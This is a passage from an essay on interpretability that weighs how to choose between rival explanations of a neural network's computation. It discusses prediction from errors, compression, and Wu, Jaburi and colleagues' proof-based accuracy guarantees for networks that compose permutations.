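If neither general argument succeeds, researchers still have to decide between particular descriptions. Testing new values helps only if the descriptions imply different outputs. It can distinguish a rotation from a bank with strong thresholds, but not from the bank with raw scores, because the rotation and that bank compute the same function and there is no further fact about use.

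Errors can provide stronger evidence. The angle account of the Pizza explains why a single circle fails for inputs on nearly opposite sides. A list of the numbers that activate each neuron, without the strengths, doesn't predict this failure. But GPT-J's errors of exactly 10 and the effect of "@@" on Haiku's line breaks are each consistent with both kinds of description.

A description also gains support if researchers can use it to predict parts of a network and then find them. After finding one boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues reasoned from the geometry that one head could not produce enough curvature in the output. They predicted that there had to be others, and then found them.

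Another option is to prefer the shorter description. The philosophers Suñé and Martínez defend a version of this idea for patterns in general. They follow a tradition, started by Dennett, that counts a pattern as real if it lets us compress the data. But a description's length depends on its vocabulary. A rotation has a short description only if the language already contains sines and cosines. We can also divide the same data into pattern and noise in many ways, so we have to choose between a short, rough description and a long, exact one.

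In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) made this comparison precise by measuring length and accuracy together. They trained 100 small networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects, a task with 120 rearrangements and so 14,400 pairs. One earlier explanation used cosets, such as the 24 rearrangements that send the first object to the third place. According to another, the networks represent rearrangements as matrices and multiply them. The patterns behind both explanations appeared in all 100 networks.

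Wu and colleagues turned explanations into programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. Testing every pair of inputs took 2.20 seconds per network and gave the exact accuracy, which averaged 100 percent. A useful explanation should give a good guarantee in less time. The coset explanation guaranteed 0 percent for every network, and they couldn't get a useful guarantee from the matrix explanation either.

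Their own explanation combines the two. It uses sets of vectors, and every rearrangement permutes the vectors within each set. The simplest set has five vectors, one for each object. Each neuron's input and output weights come from a pair of these vectors, so the neurons still detect cosets. The explanation also specifies how strongly each neuron responds and how the neurons combine. These details imply that the score for a candidate answer depends only on how that answer differs from the correct one, just as a Clock's score depends only on *a* + *b* − *c*.

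This explanation guaranteed 50.4 percent accuracy on average, in 0.75 seconds. For the 55 networks in which Wu and colleagues found no departure from it, the average guarantee was 91.7 percent. The improvement came from adding the relations between detectors, which also make the seven weekday detectors a rotation. Rearrangements are separate items with no continuous quantity underlying them, so an encoding can support calculation without being continuous.

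Wu and colleagues warn against treating the 0 percent as a refutation of the coset explanation, because some of the assumptions they made in turning an informal explanation into a proof may have been too pessimistic. They are also cautious about the interventions that earlier researchers used to support the explanation. When they repeated these on a network that could not work in the proposed way, the results still seemed to support it.
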